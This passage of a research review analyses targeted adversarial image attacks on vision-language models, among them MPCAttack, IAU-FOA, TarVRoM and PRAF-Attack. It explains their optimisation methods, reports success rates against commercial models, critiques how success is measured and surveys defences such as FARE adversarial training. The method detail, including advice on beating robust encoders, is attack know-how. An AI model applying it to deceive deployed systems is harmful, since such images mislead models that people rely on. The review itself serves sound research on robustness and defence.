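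The paper credits much of the gain to "collaborative" optimisation, in which the attack joins the vectors from the different kinds of encoder into one long vector before comparing images. This step changes less than the description suggests. MPCAttack first scales each part to length 1. Joining three such parts gives a vector of length √3, so the cosine between two joined vectors is

$$\frac{\cos_1+\cos_2+\cos_3}{\sqrt3\cdot\sqrt3} = \frac{\cos_1+\cos_2+\cos_3}{3}.$$

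This is the ordinary average of the separate similarities. Any advantage over averaging must come from the other changes, such as the push away from the original photograph or the use of descriptions.

On four open VLMs, FOA-Attack averaged 48.6% with its original surrogates and 58.1% with the additional kinds of encoder. MPCAttack averaged 63.3%, so the encoders account for about two thirds of the difference between the two methods. Most of the rest came from one model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Li, Xu and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on commercial models.

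### IAU-FOA: unbalanced transport and changes of light

Jia and colleagues revised their FOA-Attack in 2026. The new method, IAU-FOA, uses the same five surrogates as MPCAttack and makes two main changes.

In ordinary (balanced) optimal transport, the transport plan must match every cluster in full, even those that resemble nothing in the target. Suppose the photograph has two clusters. The first has a similarity of 0.8 to the target's fur and 0.2 to its sand, while the second has similarities of 0.3 and 0.1. Balanced transport gives each cluster half of the total weight, so the second cluster has to match the sand at a similarity of 0.1. This poor match causes about 82% of the local loss. An attack that follows gradients from this match may exploit a coincidence in one surrogate.

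Unbalanced transport lets the plan leave part of a cluster unmatched, subject to a penalty. IAU-FOA lowers this penalty for clusters whose best match is weak. With its default settings, the second cluster's share of the weight in the example falls from 50% to about 13.5%, so the optimiser can concentrate on the match that is more likely to hold for other encoders.

The other change simulates different lighting. At every step, the method makes five copies of the altered photograph with pixel values multiplied by 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and changes the strength of red, green and blue separately in each. It averages the gradients over these copies, so the perturbation depends less on exact brightness or colour.

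In the main test, Jia and colleagues tested every attack in the table with the same five surrogates, perturbation budget of 16/255, and 1,000 pairs of photographs and target images. An attack again needed a similarity score of at least 0.5 to count as a success.

| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 29.6% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 35.0% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
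| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 34.2% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 34.0% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 47.4% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 58.1% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Average | 34.8% | 39.7% | 58.9% | 75.0% |

A second version of M-Attack, which focuses on finer details, averaged 53.7%.

These averages give little indication of how often one image deceives all six models. For IAU-FOA, the share of images that do so can't exceed 67.2%, its rate on GPT-5.4. If the models failed independently, the share would be about 18%. Jia and colleagues don't report the true figure, but it is probably higher than 18% because some pairs of images are likely to be easier to attack on every model.

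They also removed the parts of IAU-FOA one at a time, using 100 pairs. Average success was 85.5% for the full method, 67.5% without the simulated lighting, 69.2% without cluster matching, and 81.2% when balanced transport replaced unbalanced transport. Unbalanced transport therefore added only about 4 points. Colour changes could not replace crops in M-Attack, so they seem to work best in addition to other transformations.

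The full method scored 85.5%, well above its 75.0% in the main test. Jia and colleagues had chosen three of its settings using 100 pairs and the commercial models' answers, which could have inflated the result. But MPCAttack and the second M-Attack also scored about 10 points higher on 100 pairs than on 1,000, so the higher score apparently came from easier pairs.

The benefit of adjusting the surrogates' weights is less certain. Equal weights lowered average success to 80.0%, while random weights gave 81.7%, and some of these differences may be due to chance. The weighting rule also makes only small adjustments when the similarity scores change slowly. For example, if one encoder's score rises by 10% between two evaluations while the other four stay the same, its weight increases from 1 to 1.08.

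Jia and colleagues also prove that optimal transport can help on a hidden model. The proof assumes that only the gradients of correct matches point in a helpful direction on that model. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish this for any commercial system, and they compare optimal transport with matching every cluster equally to every other, not with ordinary whole-image matching.

### TarVRoM: one perturbation for any image

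All the attacks above compute a new perturbation for each photograph. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Make Anything Match Your Target*, wanted one perturbation per target image that would work on photographs the attacker had never seen, and on commercial models. They first called their method MCRMO-Attack in January 2026 and later renamed it TarVRoM. The objective averages over source photographs as well as encoders:

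$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell\big(x_j+\delta,\;x_t;\;E_m\big).$$

The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between an altered photograph and the target image in encoder m. The attacker has n photographs, 20 in the main tests.

Lu and colleagues found that methods like M-Attack and FOA-Attack adapt badly to this setting, and they name three difficulties. The first is noise in the optimisation. Each step picks a random photograph, then random crops of it and the target image. One step might match a road sign with a dog's ear, and the next might match a tree with wet sand. The gradient then depends more on these random choices than on the overall goal.

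TarVRoM reduces the noise by comparing each photograph with four random crops of the target image, plus one centred on the area to which the encoder pays most attention. For m independent random crops, the variance of the averaged gradient is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_m) = \frac1m\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat g_1).$$

Using more target crops reduces only the noise that those crops cause. If they caused a third of all the noise and the contributions added up, using four crops instead of one would reduce the total by a quarter. Going from two crops to four raised the success rate against GPT-4o on unseen photographs from 42.0% to 61.7%. Using eight or sixteen made no clear further difference.

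The second difficulty comes from matching individual patches. A perturbation made for one photograph can use that photograph's details, such as by turning a particular shadow into the outline of a cat. A universal perturbation must also work on photographs without that shadow. Many patches of a new photograph have nothing in common with the target, and forcing them to match only adds misleading gradients.

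TarVRoM therefore gives each patch a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r-\gamma}{\alpha}\right).$$

Here r is the patch's highest cosine similarity to any cluster of the target, γ is a threshold, α sets how sharp the transition is, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Patches with a high weight move towards the target, while the loss encourages the others to keep their original representation. This resembles the reasoning behind unbalanced transport, though TarVRoM applies it to individual patches.

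The third difficulty is that, with only 20 photographs, the result depends heavily on where the optimisation begins. Lu and colleagues use many targets to prepare a shared perturbation from which attacks on later targets start. In each round, they briefly adapt copies of the current perturbation to several targets, then move the original part of the way towards the average of the results. For example, if one colour value starts at 0 and ends at +6, +4, +8 and −2 for four targets, the average is +4, so a half step moves the starting value to +2.

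Lu and colleagues tested 100 target images with a budget of 16/255, using 20 photographs to optimise each perturbation and 30 others to test it. The universal baseline, UAP, is their own adaptation of FOA-Attack's objective. The table gives success on unseen photographs first, then on the photographs used for optimisation. The threshold was 0.3, so these rates are not comparable with those for IAU-FOA.

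| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 3.4% / 91.2% | 3.0% / 80.3% | 2.6% / 14.5% |
| FOA-Attack | 3.3% / 93.0% | 3.1% / 85.4% | 2.6% / 18.0% |
| UAP | 38.0% / 66.7% | 36.8% / 61.3% | 8.7% / 13.8% |
| TarVRoM | 61.7% / 85.5% | 56.7% / 75.5% | 15.9% / 25.0% |

On unseen photographs, TarVRoM beat the best universal baseline by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. On Claude, it beat another universal method that uses text as its target by only 5 points.

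M-Attack and FOA-Attack almost always failed when Lu and colleagues added a perturbation made for one photograph to another. In practice, though, an attacker can compute a new perturbation for each photograph. On GPT-4o, the two attacks then succeed 91% to 93% of the time, compared with 61.7% for TarVRoM, which reuses one perturbation on new pictures. On Gemini 2.0, the rates are 80% to 85% and 56.7%. Reusing one perturbation thus lowers the success rate by roughly 25 to 30 points on these two models. It lowers the rate very little on Claude, where neither approach works well.

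Optimising on more photographs raised the success rate on unseen ones. With two photographs, success on GPT-4o was 95% on those two but 9% on unseen ones. With five, the rates were 98% and 27%; with ten, 87% and 42%; and with twenty, 86% and 62%. Success on unseen photographs was still rising at twenty, so a larger collection might improve it further.

In Lu and colleagues' tests of the separate parts, the additional target crops contributed 13.0 points of the 23.7-point gain on GPT-4o, the weighting of patches another 1.0 and the prepared starting point 9.7. The weighting added 8 points without the additional crops, so the two techniques seem to solve much the same problem.

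The prepared start also saves time on each target. With it, the method reached 54.7% on GPT-4o after 50 rounds of adaptation, compared with 52.0% after 300 rounds from zero. However, the published algorithm draws its practice targets from the same pool as the final test targets, an advantage the baselines did not have. Lu and colleagues report that the method also adapts well to targets outside the pool.

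TarVRoM's success rates are averages over photographs. If its failures on GPT-4o were independent from one photograph to the next, one perturbation would deceive the model on all three of three given photographs 23% of the time. It would deceive GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude on the same photograph at most 15.9% of the time.

### What older model versions cannot show

The best-known results are for models that developers have since replaced. The newest models in M-Attack's tests are GPT-4.5, o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7. TarVRoM's main results cover GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude model without a version number, and its appendix covers others, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Jia and colleagues tested newer models, and in August 2026 they added GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. IAU-FOA succeeded on 56% to 61% of images against the three GPT-5.6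 models, 76% against Claude Opus 5 and 81% against Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Jia and colleagues and Li, Xu and colleagues both tested MPCAttack with the same five surrogates, budget, number of steps and threshold, so its results can be compared across model versions.

| Developer | Li, Xu and colleagues | Jia and colleagues, main test | Jia and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 78%, GPT-5 88% | GPT-5.4 39%, GPT-5.5 45% | GPT-5.6 models 25% to 32% |
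| Google | Gemini 2.0 79% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 68%, 3.5 Flash 67% | Gemini 3.7 Flash 71% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 8% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 62%, Opus 4.8 72% | Claude Opus 5 68% |

Between the two groups' tests, Claude went from the most resistant model to one of the most vulnerable, while OpenAI's models became much harder to attack. The groups used different target images, slightly different prompts and different judges, but these differences applied to all three developers, so they can't easily explain why one developer's rate rose and another's fell. The developers may have changed their vision encoders or the way they prepare uploaded images, but they don't publish enough detail for outsiders to tell.

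A high rate on GPT-4o doesn't show that OpenAI's current models are equally vulnerable, and Claude 3.5's resistance didn't reliably predict that of its successors. Newer models aren't necessarily safer either, since GPT-5 was easier to attack than GPT-4o. Attacks also change. IAU-FOA roughly doubled MPCAttack's success rates on the GPT-5.6 models, which would seem to resist most embedding attacks if judged by MPCAttack's results alone.

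The tests also cover a narrow kind of use. M-Attack and IAU-FOA start from 224-by-224-pixel photographs, and the main experiments prompt the model for a short description. A user who uploads a large photograph and asks a specific question might get a different result.

### Why matching embeddings transfers

Schaeffer and colleagues optimised jailbreak images to make models output particular words, but the images failed on nearly every unseen VLM. The attacks above use three to five surrogates, compared with eight in the largest jailbreak ensembles, yet they succeed against many commercial models most of the time.

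The most likely explanation is the same as for open models. Every competent vision model can interpret a picture of a dog, while an attack on the output words may rely on embeddings that no photograph would produce. The embedding attack also doesn't require predicting the hidden language model's wording, because it leaves the choice of words to that model.

M-Attack's comparison of crops with whole images supports the idea that recognisable detail matters, because the perturbations that most closely fitted the surrogates' embeddings transferred worst. However, crops also make it harder to overfit to one exact view, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

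The results on reasoning models support the claim that the language model has little effect on whether an attack succeeds. M-Attack was about as successful on o1 as on GPT-4o, and on the thinking versions of Gemini and Claude as on the ordinary ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two models in each pair share vision components and that the additional reasoning happens only in text. If so, a large change to the language model barely affected the attack's success. The developers have not confirmed that the vision components are the same.

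Another part of the explanation may be that commercial encoders resemble the public ones. On open VLMs, MPCAttack weakened most when Li, Xu and colleagues removed the CLIP encoders. They attribute this to the similarity between CLIP and the encoders in those VLMs. M-Attack's dependence on one particular surrogate when attacking Claude 3.5 also supports this explanation. Nobody outside the companies can compare the encoders directly, so the resemblance remains an inference for commercial models.

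Matching embeddings is not enough by itself. AttackVLM, which only matches embeddings, succeeded on 2% of images against GPT-4o, compared with 95% for M-Attack. The choice of surrogates and the random crops account for most of this difference. An output-level attack with the same surrogates, crops and changes of lighting might also transfer better than the jailbreaks did. None of the papers on M-Attack, TarVRoM, MPCAttack and IAU-FOA reports such a comparison, so the most important part of the explanation, that computing the loss at the encoder works better than computing it at the output, remains untested on commercial models.

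These papers also don't report a many-to-many perturbation on a commercial model. TarVRoM uses the same target for every photograph. In principle, an attacker could use the same objective with one target image for street crossings and another for roundabouts. But averaging over varied photographs favours changes that have the same effect on all of them, while a many-to-many perturbation must affect different scenes differently. TarVRoM's success with one target is therefore weak evidence that one perturbation could control several outputs on a model the attacker can't inspect.

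## How success is measured, and how far the figures can be trusted

The same altered photograph can count as a success in one paper and a failure in another, because researchers judge the model's answer by different tests.

### One answer, several verdicts

Suppose an attacker alters the street photograph to make a VLM describe a dog running on a beach. The model answers, "A brown dog stands at a street crossing beside a stop sign, with a cyclist behind it." This answer includes the target object, the dog, but also most of the original scene.

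Exact match, which Li and colleagues used for their many-to-many perturbation, is the strictest test. The invented answer fails it, as would any paraphrase of the target sentence. The test is reasonable if a machine will read the output as a command, but too strict for embedding attacks, which don't specify the model's wording.

Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced a keyword test, KMRScore, alongside M-Attack. People write several keywords for each target image, and GPT-4o checks the answer for them. Similar words count, so "chew" can match "bite". The score is the share of keywords found, with cut-offs at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If the keywords are "dog", "running" and "beach", the invented answer scores 0.33 and passes only the lowest cut-off.

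Similarity tests score the answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the attacked model's own description of the target image. In Li, Zhao and colleagues' scoring guide, 0.3 to 0.5 means the same general theme, and 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with missing details or a different perspective. The invented answer could fall in either range, since it names the right animal but puts it in the wrong place.

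Liu and colleagues took their stricter test from MultiTrust, a benchmark for multimodal models. The test rejects descriptions that mention the target but also mention noise or poor quality. The judge model is given only the description, so a badly damaged image can pass if the attacked model doesn't mention the damage. Their looser test checks only whether the description mentions the target.

| Test | Verdict on the invented answer |
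|---|---|
| Exact match | Failure |
| Keywords: 0.25 / 0.5 / 1 | Success / failure / failure |
| Similarity: 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.7 | Success / uncertain / probably failure |
| Target mentioned | Success |
| Target mentioned, no complaint about quality | Success |

None of these tests directly measures how much of the original scene remains in the model's description. This matters for driving, because a car may still stop if its model still reports the stop sign. Several studies also prompt the model for one sentence of at most 20 words, which can hide an attack's flaws by leaving little room to mention the original scene or the noise.

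The two tests also give different results on real answers. Against GPT-4o, M-Attack passed the similarity test on 95% of images, but only 82% reached the lowest keyword cut-off and 54% the middle one. At least 13% of images therefore passed the similarity test but failed the easiest keyword test. AttackVLM, which rarely worked, passed the easiest keyword test on 7% to 9% of images but the similarity test on only 2%. Some keywords probably fit both pictures by chance.

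### PRAF-Attack and the choice of threshold

*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, May 2026) reports results at five similarity thresholds. Its method, PRAF-Attack, adds three steps to M-Attack's random crops and multiple surrogates.

PRAF-Attack begins with a coarse version of the target image, reduced to 56 by 56 pixels and enlarged again, then moves to 112 and finally 224 pixels, so the early steps follow the overall layout instead of fine texture. It also matches vectors from layers inside the encoders, choosing layers whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the final outputs. Within those layers, it compares patches at the same positions and ignores the 40% that match worst. Average success on five models fell from 81.4% to 62.8% without the choice of inner layers,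 and fell by 4 to 5 percentage points when either of the other steps was removed.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of photographs and targets, a budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5. PRAF-Attack succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-4o, 60.8% on GPT-5.4, 81.3% on Gemini 2.5, 70.2% on Gemini 3.1, 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. The next table shows how some of these rates change at higher thresholds.

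| Threshold | M-Attack, GPT-4o | MPCAttack, GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack, GPT-4o | PRAF-Attack, GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack, Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68.1% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 60.8% | 76.5% |
| 0.6 | 47.8% | 70.9% | 81.4% | 40.8% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 38.3% | 61.3% | 73.7% | 31.8% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 22.4% | 38.3% | 54.3% | 17.7% | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | 11.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

When the threshold for success rises from 0.8 to 0.9, M-Attack's success rate drops from 22.4% to 6.4% for the same pictures and answers. A statement that an attack "succeeds on GPT-4o" therefore means little without the threshold.

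PRAF-Attack came first at every threshold on all 12 models tested, so its lead doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Wang, Ma and colleagues add that the lead grows under stricter tests, especially at 0.9. On GPT-4o, the ratio of its score to MPCAttack's does rise, from 1.05 to 1.87, but the lead in percentage points peaks at 16.0 at a threshold of 0.8 and then shrinks to 9.6. Lower rankings vary more with the threshold. On GPT-4o, the second version of M-Attack trails MPCAttack by 4 points at 0.5 and leads it by about 1 at 0.8.

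Judges also seem to use only a few scores. When Li, Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack on 1,000 images, its success rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at a threshold of 0.3, 61.4% at both 0.4 and 0.5, and 39.9% at both 0.6 and 0.7. If the judge gave only exact tenths, switching from "above the threshold" to "at least the threshold" would change one of these rates by about 25 points.

Reporting the average similarity avoids choosing a cut-off for success. On GPT-4o, the average was 0.54 for M-Attack and 0.72 for PRAF-Attack. But an average of 0.5 could come from answers that are all half right or from a mix of perfect answers and complete failures, so the full distribution is more useful.

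The attacked model writes both descriptions, so its writing style may also affect the score. At a threshold of 0.9, M-Attack succeeded on 18.2% of images against LLaVA-1.6 and on 2% to 4% against the other five open models. Perhaps LLaVA-1.6 describes pictures in more uniform sentences, so its descriptions of two images are more often nearly identical. Its encoder may also be more similar to the surrogates.

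### Average, worst-target and joint success

With several targets, researchers also have to decide how to combine the results. Let $p_i$ be the success rate on target i. The average gives every target equal weight, and worst-target success is the smallest $p_i$. Joint success J over K targets has these limits:

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_{i=1}^{K}(1-p_i)\Big)\ \le\ J\ \le\ \min_i p_i .$$

Take the 66% that Li and colleagues report for five targets on Qwen2.5-VL, and suppose each target has that rate. If the failures are independent, a sequence of five decisions goes entirely as the attacker wants with a probability of

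$$0.66^5 \approx 0.125,$$

or about 13%. If all the failures fall in the same sequences, joint success is 66%. If they are spread out as widely as possible, it is zero.

The targets may also have unequal success rates. Four targets at 82.5% and one at 0% average 66%, but worst-target and joint success are both zero. If success on each target is independent of the others, joint success for a given average is highest when the rates are equal, so with five targets averaging 66%, joint success is at most 12.5%.

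The 66% is uncertain because it comes from 100 test images, 20 per target. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 75%. Raising both ends to the fifth power gives a joint success rate between 6% and 23%.

Independence is a less reliable assumption when the targets have something in common. If an attacker fixes one perturbation and then draws an unrelated image from each of five categories, the outcomes are independent by construction. Outcomes for frames from one drive can be correlated, because the frames share a camera and weather, and some perturbations work better than others. Li and colleagues found large differences between videos in their driving tests, where success averaged 62%. Suppose half the videos had a success rate of 90% and half had 34%. If failures were independent within each video, the attack would succeed on all five frames 30% of the time on average,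 compared with 9% if every video had a rate of 62%.

When one image has to fool several models, the models can often fail together. In an experiment by Bui and colleagues, an attack that weighted four classifiers equally had an average success rate of 48.3%. If the failures were independent, it would have fooled all four about 5% of the time, but it did so 28.2% of the time. Multiplying the individual success rates can therefore seriously underestimate how often an attack fools every model.

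Unusually, Bui and colleagues publish both figures. Fort reports the largest batch in which every image reached its target, and Megyeri and colleagues required every classifier to give its assigned label. All three studies used classifiers. For VLMs, Li and colleagues mainly report averages over targets, while the main results for M-Attack, PRAF-Attack and Liu and colleagues' ensembles are separate rates for each model. From PRAF-Attack's tables, we can infer only that at most 60.8% of images deceived all six commercial models at a threshold of 0.5, and at most 3.0% at 0.9.

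### Budgets, samples and targets

Success rates depend strongly on both the perturbation budget and the target object. In Liu and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the share of answers that mentioned a cat from 58% to 99%, and the share that mentioned a car from 22% to 52%. An average over five objects therefore partly reflects which five the researchers chose.

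Two attacks with the same budget can also change a picture by different amounts. Wang, Ma and colleagues measured this with PSNR, a logarithmic measure of the average squared change. Higher values mean a closer match to the original. With a budget of 16/255, M-Attack scored 28.7 decibels, PRAF-Attack 28.2 and MPCAttack 26.5. MPCAttack's average squared change was roughly 60% larger than M-Attack's. PRAF-Attack succeeded more often than MPCAttack with less distortion, which strengthens the case for it.

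This scale doesn't apply to a visible border or patch, so the 66% success rate for Li and colleagues' border can't be ranked against a rate for faint noise across the whole picture.

Many of the best-known figures come from about 100 photographs. On 1,000 images with the same threshold, M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% to 86.8% on GPT-4o, from 78% to 76.3% on Gemini 2.0 and from 29% to 19.4% on Claude 3.5. The confidence interval for 95 successes out of 100 is 89% to 98%. GPT-4o's 86.8% on the larger sample is just outside that range, and below the claimed rate of more than 90%. PRAF-Attack also scored higher on samples of 100 pairs than on 1,000, by 1.5 to 8.2 points, on all seven models tested at both sample sizes.

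Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) used an even smaller sample in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, running their targeted attacks on 25 images with three target captions each. That makes 75 attempts, but the results for the same image are probably related. With 25 independent images and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 20 percentage points.

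Malik and colleagues' untargeted tests instead use accuracy on questions and CIDEr scores for captions. Interpreting either measure requires the model's score on unaltered pictures. LLaVA with its standard encoder averaged 54.6% accuracy before any attack, so counting every wrong answer as a successful attack would give a success rate of about 45% even on unaltered pictures.

A low success rate may mean only that the attack was weak. With perturbations limited to 8/255, one run of a standard attack reduced LLaVA's average accuracy to 12.5%. A stronger procedure, which used several correct answers and repeated the attack on images on which earlier attempts had failed, reduced it to zero.

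Tuning can raise the measured success rate. Li, Zhao and colleagues used a smaller step size for Claude 3.5 than for the other models, which raised the success rate from 26% to 29%. An attacker who couldn't test images on the model beforehand would have no way to make that choice.

### Surrogates, judges and changing models

The term "black-box" applies whether or not the victim model closely resembles the surrogates. Wang, Ma and colleagues added two surrogates to M-Attack, DINOv2 and the small VLM InternVL3-1B. Success on InternVL3-78B, which is from the same family as InternVL3-1B, rose by 23 points, from 43.1% to 66.1%. On the other five open models it rose by 8 to 11 points. Similarity to the added surrogate may explain the larger gain, but a shared family name is a poor measure of overlap, since InternVL3.5-14B, a later relative, gained the least. For commercial models, outsiders don't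 know which encoder to compare.

Judges make mistakes too. If a judge wrongly accepts a share f of failed attacks and wrongly rejects a share m of successful ones, a true rate p becomes a measured rate of

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)f .$$

If a judge mislabels 5% of successful attacks as failures and 5% of failed attacks as successes, a true success rate of 60% is measured as 59%, but a true rate of 5% is measured as 9.5%. Judge error can therefore nearly double the measured success rate against a resistant model while barely changing it for a weak one.

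Some researchers check their automated judges against human review. Li, Zhao and colleagues reviewed 20% of their keyword results by hand. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports success rates of 92%, 79% and 62% on three commercial models when humans judged the results, and describes the automated rates as close to these under different caption prompts. Similar overall rates are weaker evidence than agreement on each image, because false successes and false failures can cancel out.

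Results from different groups can conflict even when the judges are fairly reliable. Three groups tested M-Attack on GPT-4o with 1,000 images, the same budget and a threshold of 0.5. Li, Zhao and colleagues got 61.4%, Li, Xu and colleagues 57.6%, and Wang, Ma and colleagues 68.1%. Each figure has a sampling error of about 3 points, which probably doesn't explain the whole spread.

Published results disagree much more on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports 9% success for M-Attack at a threshold of 0.3, with a confidence interval of 5% to 16%. Jia and colleagues got 42.5% at 0.5, although the higher threshold should have made success rarer. They gave M-Attack five surrogates, which probably helped, but Wang, Ma and colleagues used its original three and got 44.2% on "Claude 4.6", without naming the variant. Differences in the photographs, target images, image size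 or judge may explain the gap. The model may also have changed, since a company can update a model or its handling of uploaded images under the same name. We can't tell from the published figures which of these explanations is right.

### What a comparable result must state

Researchers who report a success rate should also give the exact model version, test date, prompt, image size, surrogates and number of optimisation steps. For faint noise, they should include the noise budget and preferably a measure of total distortion. For a border or patch, they should include its size and permitted colours. They should also state how many photographs they used, how they chose the targets, whether they tuned the attack on the victim model, and how often unaltered photographs pass the same test.

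If a language model judges the answers, a paper should report the judge's version, instructions and threshold, including whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as a success. If people check the judge's decisions, the paper should report both false positives and false negatives.

When an attack has several targets, researchers should report the success rate for each target and the joint success rate alongside the average. They should also state which outcomes they group together, such as the results for one image on six models or for five frames from one drive. If the tests already use the same images on every model, researchers can calculate the joint rate without further queries.

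Publishing the model's answers would let others apply a different test without repeating the attack. Li, Zhao and colleagues have released their altered photographs, so others can try them on newer models. But nobody can collect new answers from a version its developer has withdrawn.

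## Experiments on defended models

A defence that lowers an attack's success rate on each demand will usually lower its joint success rate by more. For example, if a defence lowers the success rate on each of five independent demands from 90% to 60%, the rate at which the attack meets all five drops from 59% to 8%.

Real failures are rarely independent, though. The four classifiers that Bui and colleagues attacked had all been trained to resist attacks, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Without the same test on undefended classifiers, we can't tell whether the defence widened the gap between average and joint success. Most defence tests on VLMs measure one demand at a time, so they provide only indirect evidence on this question.

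### Adversarial training of the vision encoder

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model at every training step and then adjusts its weights to withstand the attack. For a vision encoder E, the objective is

$$\min_E\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(E,\ x_i+\delta_i\big).$$

The inner maximisation is an ordinary PGD attack on each training image. The outer minimisation changes the encoder.

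The first version of adversarial training for CLIP was TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), from 2022. According to the review *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), TeCoA's developers realised that standard adversarial training breaks the link between CLIP's images and texts. TeCoA therefore compares each attacked image with the text embeddings of ImageNet's labels and trains the encoder to match it to the correct label. This training is supervised because it needs the labels.

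In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two weaknesses of TeCoA. It protects only the relation to ImageNet's labels, so embeddings of other things can become distorted. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. Training could change an embedding from (3, 4) to (30, 40) without affecting the loss, but a VLM's projector, which uses the full vector, would receive a very different input.

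Their own method, FARE, is unsupervised. Its loss is the squared distance

$$\ell = \|E(x+\delta)-E_0(x)\|_2^2,$$

where E₀ is the original encoder. The attacked image must stay close to the embedding that the clean image used to have. A developer can then swap the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. FARE took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation for CLIP's original training.

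The table gives results for LLaVA, averaged over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. Both robust encoders had a training budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | Unaltered images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

Training FARE with a budget of 2/255 instead kept the score on unaltered images at 71.1 but reduced the score under the stronger attack to 20.1.

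FARE's loss also limits what a shared perturbation can do. Suppose the clean embeddings of two photographs are 10 units apart, and a perturbation within the budget can move each by at most 2 units. The attacked embeddings are then between 6 and 14 units apart, which excludes many combinations of targets. But the same limit excludes distant targets even for a single photograph. PGD only approximates the largest embedding shift during training, so the 2 units would be only an estimate of the limit.

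Later methods vary the loss or the amount of training. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) aligns clean and attacked views of an image by cosine similarity, while *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses text guidance again. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains CLIP on attacked images from the start of pretraining, because short fine-tuning reduces performance on clean images too much. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), FARE beat TeCoA on ten of eleven clean-image scores, and the paper's new text-guided method beat FARE on ten.

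### LLaVA rebuilt around robust encoders

In June 2026, Malik and colleagues, unlike FARE, let the robust encoder differ from CLIP and trained the rest of LLaVA to work with it. Most of the encoders were already public. AdvXL-G had been adversarially pretrained on web-scale images and captions, then adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. AdvXLCLIP-L had only the pretraining, and a smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, had been trained only on ImageNet. In one version, they also attacked LLaVA with a budget of 4/255 while training its projector and language model.

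The next table compares results on clean images with results under APGD-Ensemble, a white-box attack, at 8/255. "Ensemble" refers to the attack's several stages, not to several surrogates.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
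| AdvXL-G | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA also attacked in training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

On clean images, the most robust version lost about 8% of its captioning score and 5 percentage points of accuracy. It still answered far fewer questions correctly under attack than on clean images. Attacking LLaVA during training helped only with a robust encoder. With ordinary CLIP, this training cut the captioning score on clean images to 54.8 and left performance under attack near zero.

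The researchers also tried to stop the model from naming the main object in 100 photographs, using a transfer attack with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attack combined CWA and SSA on five kinds of surrogate model, including SigLIP and three sizes of vision transformer. LLaVA was 10% to 12% more accurate with AdvXLCLIP encoders than with the closest robust alternatives. If these are percentage points, the difference is 10 to 12 photographs. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported the same range for different encoders.

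The 16/255 attack was probably easier to resist because none of its named surrogates is identified as robust. In separate tests at 8/255, perturbations made for LLaVA with ordinary CLIP reduced the captioning score of LLaVA with FARE only from 117 to 114, while perturbations made for AdvXL-H, a robust encoder, reduced it to 97. An attacker who expects a robust model would therefore do better to include robust surrogates.

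### When the defence becomes a target

Other defences change the input image rather than the model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which may include part of the perturbation. Purification methods such as DiffPure add random noise and then use an image generator to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation.

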